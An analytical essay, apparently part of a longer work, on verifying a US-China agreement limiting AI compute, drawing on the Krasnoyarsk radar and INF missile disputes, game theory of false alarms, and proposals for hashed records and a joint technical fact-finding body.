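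An alarm is safer if it automatically triggers a small, reversible step, such as an inspection within days. If inspectors cleared nine out of ten false alarms and confirmed every real violation, the 5 percent error rate would fall to 0.5 percent. O'Neill gives a similar example from nuclear testing, in which a suspicious tremor gives the other side the right to drill for radioactivity. Drilling would almost eliminate false accusations, though the system might still miss some explosions. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) notes that inspections can deter evasion by changing its value to the evader as well as the chance of detection. A state that expects inspectors may have to make its secret cluster smaller or slower.

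Better monitoring can make an alarm less convincing, because it also deters cheating. In O'Neill's model, a state decides whether to cheat knowing how good the monitoring is. An old monitor reads "guilty" for 30 percent of violations and 20 percent of honest conduct. An improved monitor reads "guilty" for 76 percent of violations and 10 percent of honest conduct. Cheating falls from 53 percent of the time to 12 percent, and the inspecting state is better off. But a "guilty" reading from the improved monitor is right only 50 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent before, because the other side cheats so much less often. An agreement that deters cheating well could therefore produce alarms that are unusually hard to interpret.

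### When only one side sees the alarm

Two states can tolerate some false alarms if both see the same ones. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described how a cartel might do this. Its members can't see one another's sales, only the market price, and a low price could mean either cheating or weak demand. Whenever the price falls below an agreed level, they all compete hard for a fixed time and then return to restraint. They do this even if nobody has cheated, because members would start cheating if low prices went unpunished. Since they all see the same price, they all know when the punishment starts and ends.

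Suppose the two states in the repeated version of Gan's example respond to each shared alarm by racing for one round and then pausing again. Let $h$ be the chance of an alarm when one of them cheats and $f$ the chance when both are honest. Complying pays if a state gives the next round a weight of at least

$$\delta \geq \frac{T-C}{(h-f)(C-R)-f(T-C)}.$$

With $h$ at 80 percent and $f$ at 5 percent, that is 0.7/1.09, or about 0.64. This is twice the 0.32 needed when cheating is always detected and the race is permanent, but a patient government could still meet it. Two honest states would race in about one round in 21. In practice, even that could be too often for AI, because engineers keep what they learn during a race, so the next pause starts from a more dangerous level. A lighter punishment that still hurt would be better.

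The scheme breaks down if each side sees only its own alarms. If Washington responds to an alarm that Beijing can't see, Beijing sees an unprovoked American violation and retaliates, and Washington takes the retaliation as further proof of cheating. Washington could also fail to punish a real violation. If it believes that Beijing has every reason to comply, it will dismiss an alarm as an error and see no point in a punishment that would also hurt the United States. But if Beijing expects that, it has less reason to comply.

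Cooperation is much harder to sustain with such private signals, according to the research Michihiro Kandori surveyed in 2002. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, showed that under some conditions players can recover much of that cooperation by regularly announcing what they have seen. The players must have no reason to lie, which is hard to arrange if an accuser gains from the accusation. A penalty that makes the offender pause while the injured state advances gives the injured state a good reason to carry it out, but also a reason to invent the offence. The accuser's honesty matters much less if both sides can check the evidence themselves.

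### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory and facing outward. A large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty prohibited. In July 1983 American intelligence found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, 2018). Construction had probably begun one or two years earlier.

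The receiver building eventually reached about 270 feet, so Moscow could hardly deny that the radar existed. It disputed the radar's purpose. It said the radar would track objects in space, and that nobody could judge its compliance before it was switched on. The treaty did not restrict space-tracking radars. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve them, and then for advance notice of them, but got neither.

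The United States raised the radar in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission a few months after finding it, and the Soviets said it was for space tracking. A presidential report in January 1984 called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and the next report, in February 1985, called it a violation without qualification. From 1985, ministers and presidents took over most of the discussion. That October, the Soviets offered to stop building the radar if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and England, which they said were also illegal. The United States replied that it was only modernising radars that the treaty already allowed.

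Some Soviet officials knew that the Americans were right about Krasnoyarsk. Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote in December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty, according to a document on George Washington University's website. Another document on the site shows that officials considered offering, as a last resort, to dismantle the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. Moscow publicly made much the same offer in July 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

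Washington refused to make concessions in return for Soviet compliance with a treaty already in force. After a meeting in Geneva ended that year without progress on the Krasnoyarsk radar, it declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the station was gone and said it might declare a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviets then handed the station to their Academy of Sciences and proposed an international space centre there, with visits by American experts. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said that the dispute had become a matter of "face". The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* had suggested a less confrontational solution, in which the Soviets could dismantle the radar but salvage some of their investment for other uses.

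In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the station unconditionally. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Shevardnadze implied that the military had misled the country's leaders, and said they had needed time to learn the truth. That may be true, but Katayev had written his note almost three years earlier. Dismantling began around May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

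The Americans were right that the radar broke the treaty, but they may have overestimated its significance. Their reports listed it among signs that Moscow might be preparing a nationwide missile defence. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019), Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state that it was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets had chosen its site for convenience and to save money. That fits a 1986 CIA assessment, which found that the radar closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network.

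The dispute over the radar took more than six years to resolve, even though satellites could photograph the building. The commission contributed little. The dispute ended because Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons and Washington would not sign one while the radar stood. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, but add that Moscow might have held out longer under a different leader.

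### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials reportedly noticed suspicious Russian activity by 2008, raised it with Moscow in 2013, and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied the violation, and American officials did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017.

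In November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, said Russia had first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher on land. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. To prove this, the United States had to show that both kinds of test used the same missile, but it was reluctant to reveal how it knew.

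*U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) reports that the treaty's Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 for the first time in 13 years and made no progress. At its next session, in December 2017, the Americans reportedly gave the missile's serial number and the date and place of a launch. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Russians replied that such tests were legal under Article VII, paragraph 11. That paragraph covers tests from fixed launchers on land of missiles not meant for use on land. The evidence had narrowed the dispute from whether a test took place to what the missile was for. VOA reports that the United States raised the violation in more than 30 bilateral meetings altogether, and that technical experts discussed it at six meetings.

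After the United States named the missile, Russia admitted that it existed but said it could fly no more than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that its missile-defence launchers in Romania couldn't fire banned cruise missiles. Brookings had earlier suggested a similar arrangement, with the commission working out how American experts could examine the missile. The United States rejected Russia's offer and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, arguing that an inspection could not confirm how far it flew.

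Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press, but no American or NATO officials came. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a research project run by the analyst Pavel Podvig, argued that the briefing had at least been specific, and that the United States should now say exactly where Russia was wrong. The canister could not establish the missile's range, but by staying away, the Americans gave up a chance to ask awkward questions in front of witnesses.

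The treaty ended in August 2019, and Russia kept the missile. President Trump had also said he was leaving because the treaty did not bind China. That made it easier for Russia to call the accusation a pretext, even though the Obama administration had been the first to accuse Russia.

In both disputes, the commission let the accuser present its evidence and the accused formally answer, but it could not make either side accept the other's account. An American secretary of defence, quoted by Roberts, called the earlier commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". That seems unfair, because the commission could decide nothing without Soviet consent. Both accused governments also used a counter-charge to turn a demand for compliance into an offer to trade.

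Governments had time to argue for six years about a radar or a missile, but the response window in *Agreements Have a Clock* is at most a year.

### What digital records would change

In the INF dispute, the Russians held the best records of how far the missile flew, and the Americans couldn't check them. Under a compute agreement, the operator would give inspectors hashes of its records before anyone made an accusation. If the checking centre re-ran the calculation in a suspicious record and got a different result, each government could repeat the calculation and see the mismatch.

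Washington also wouldn't have to reveal what led it to that record, whether a spy, a power meter or chance. To protect a source further, it could mix a few deliberately chosen records with several hundred random ones. This would work only if the agreement allowed some deliberate choices and the operator couldn't tell which they were.

Shared evidence would help with other countries too. Iklé thought evidence of a violation had to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts describes how American allies came to doubt Washington's evidence after the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using "yellow rain" toxins in Asia, and after it bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that it linked to weapons. Roberts also suspects that some governments would rather argue about evidence than join in penalties. A failed re-run would give those governments less to dispute,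 provided they could see enough of the data to check it.

The two governments could handle a disputed test of a model in a similar way, by repeating it on the same model inside a trusted execution environment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes these environments as protected areas of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. But the paper warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

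Both governments might accept every number in a log and still disagree about what the agreement's text means, such as whether merged models count as one training run or several. They could attach worked examples to the agreement, including merged models and work split between sites, and add more each year.

Records from declared sites also wouldn't help if Washington accused China of running an undeclared cluster. Washington would have to rely on photographs and spies, and Beijing would deny the accusation, much as in the dispute between Washington and Moscow over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

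### Refusing to produce the record

Inspectors can use a hash only if the operator hands over the file it was computed from, and keeping a log doesn't ensure that the operator will. The agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Both governments would see the refusal and could establish that the record was missing without guessing what it contained.

A state's refusal to produce the record is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states rarely refuse. Suppose an alarm is right 46 percent of the time, and 90 percent of cheaters would refuse. If 20 percent of honest states would also refuse, to protect other secrets, the chance of cheating after a refusal rises to 79 percent, which barely reaches the level at which restarting development makes sense. If only 5 percent of honest states would refuse, it rises to 94 percent. The inspection should therefore expose as little as possible,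 to protect secrets and give honest states fewer reasons to refuse.

After two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that when a state has exclusive control of the place where the evidence lies, its accuser may rely more freely on inference. In the same case, Britain refused to produce some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court declined to draw a conclusion against it. Two governments without a court would need to agree in advance which approach to follow when one of them controls or withholds the evidence.

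They would also have to set the penalty for refusing a demand. If it is lighter than the penalty for admitting to a violation, every cheater will refuse. If it is as heavy, an honest state may be punished severely for protecting a military secret in the same files. The agreement could reduce the problem by letting the accused state choose how to answer. That state might let the checking centre examine the file and report only whether it matched the log, or admit inspectors to the building with the sensitive equipment covered. A state that had not accepted any option by the deadline would lose the use of the chips in question until it complied. A yearly quota on demands, like the one on notices, would discourage misuse.

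### A technical body that reports facts

Two rivals can agree to have someone establish the facts without agreeing to accept a verdict. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain came close to war, but the two governments agreed to have a commission of five admirals, including one from each side, investigate. The commission reported that no torpedo boats had been there and, as the governments had asked, assigned responsibility. Its report was not binding, but Russia paid compensation.

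A US-China body could have a narrower task. An equal number of engineers from each country would follow a written procedure and report, for example, that 14 of 720 records did not reproduce, or that a building's power supply could support 9,000 chips. They would not say whether anyone had violated the agreement, so governments should find them easier to accept than judges, and companies should be more willing to let them in.

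The body should be able to report without unanimity, because otherwise the accused government could block a report as easily as it could block a challenge inspection. If the engineers disagreed, each team would give both governments its own figures, along with the data and method behind them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day evaluate models without revealing secrets. For now, it would probably be harder to persuade Washington and Beijing to trust the same AI system than to trust a group of engineers.

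A government could still use fact-finding to stall. The agreement could set a deadline of, say, ten days, after which each government would act on the evidence it had. The suspected chips could stay idle until then, so that a cheater would gain nothing by delaying. An honest state would lose ten days' work on those chips. If the engineers found nothing, the agreement could require the accuser to idle the same number of its own chips for ten days in return, which would also discourage careless accusations.
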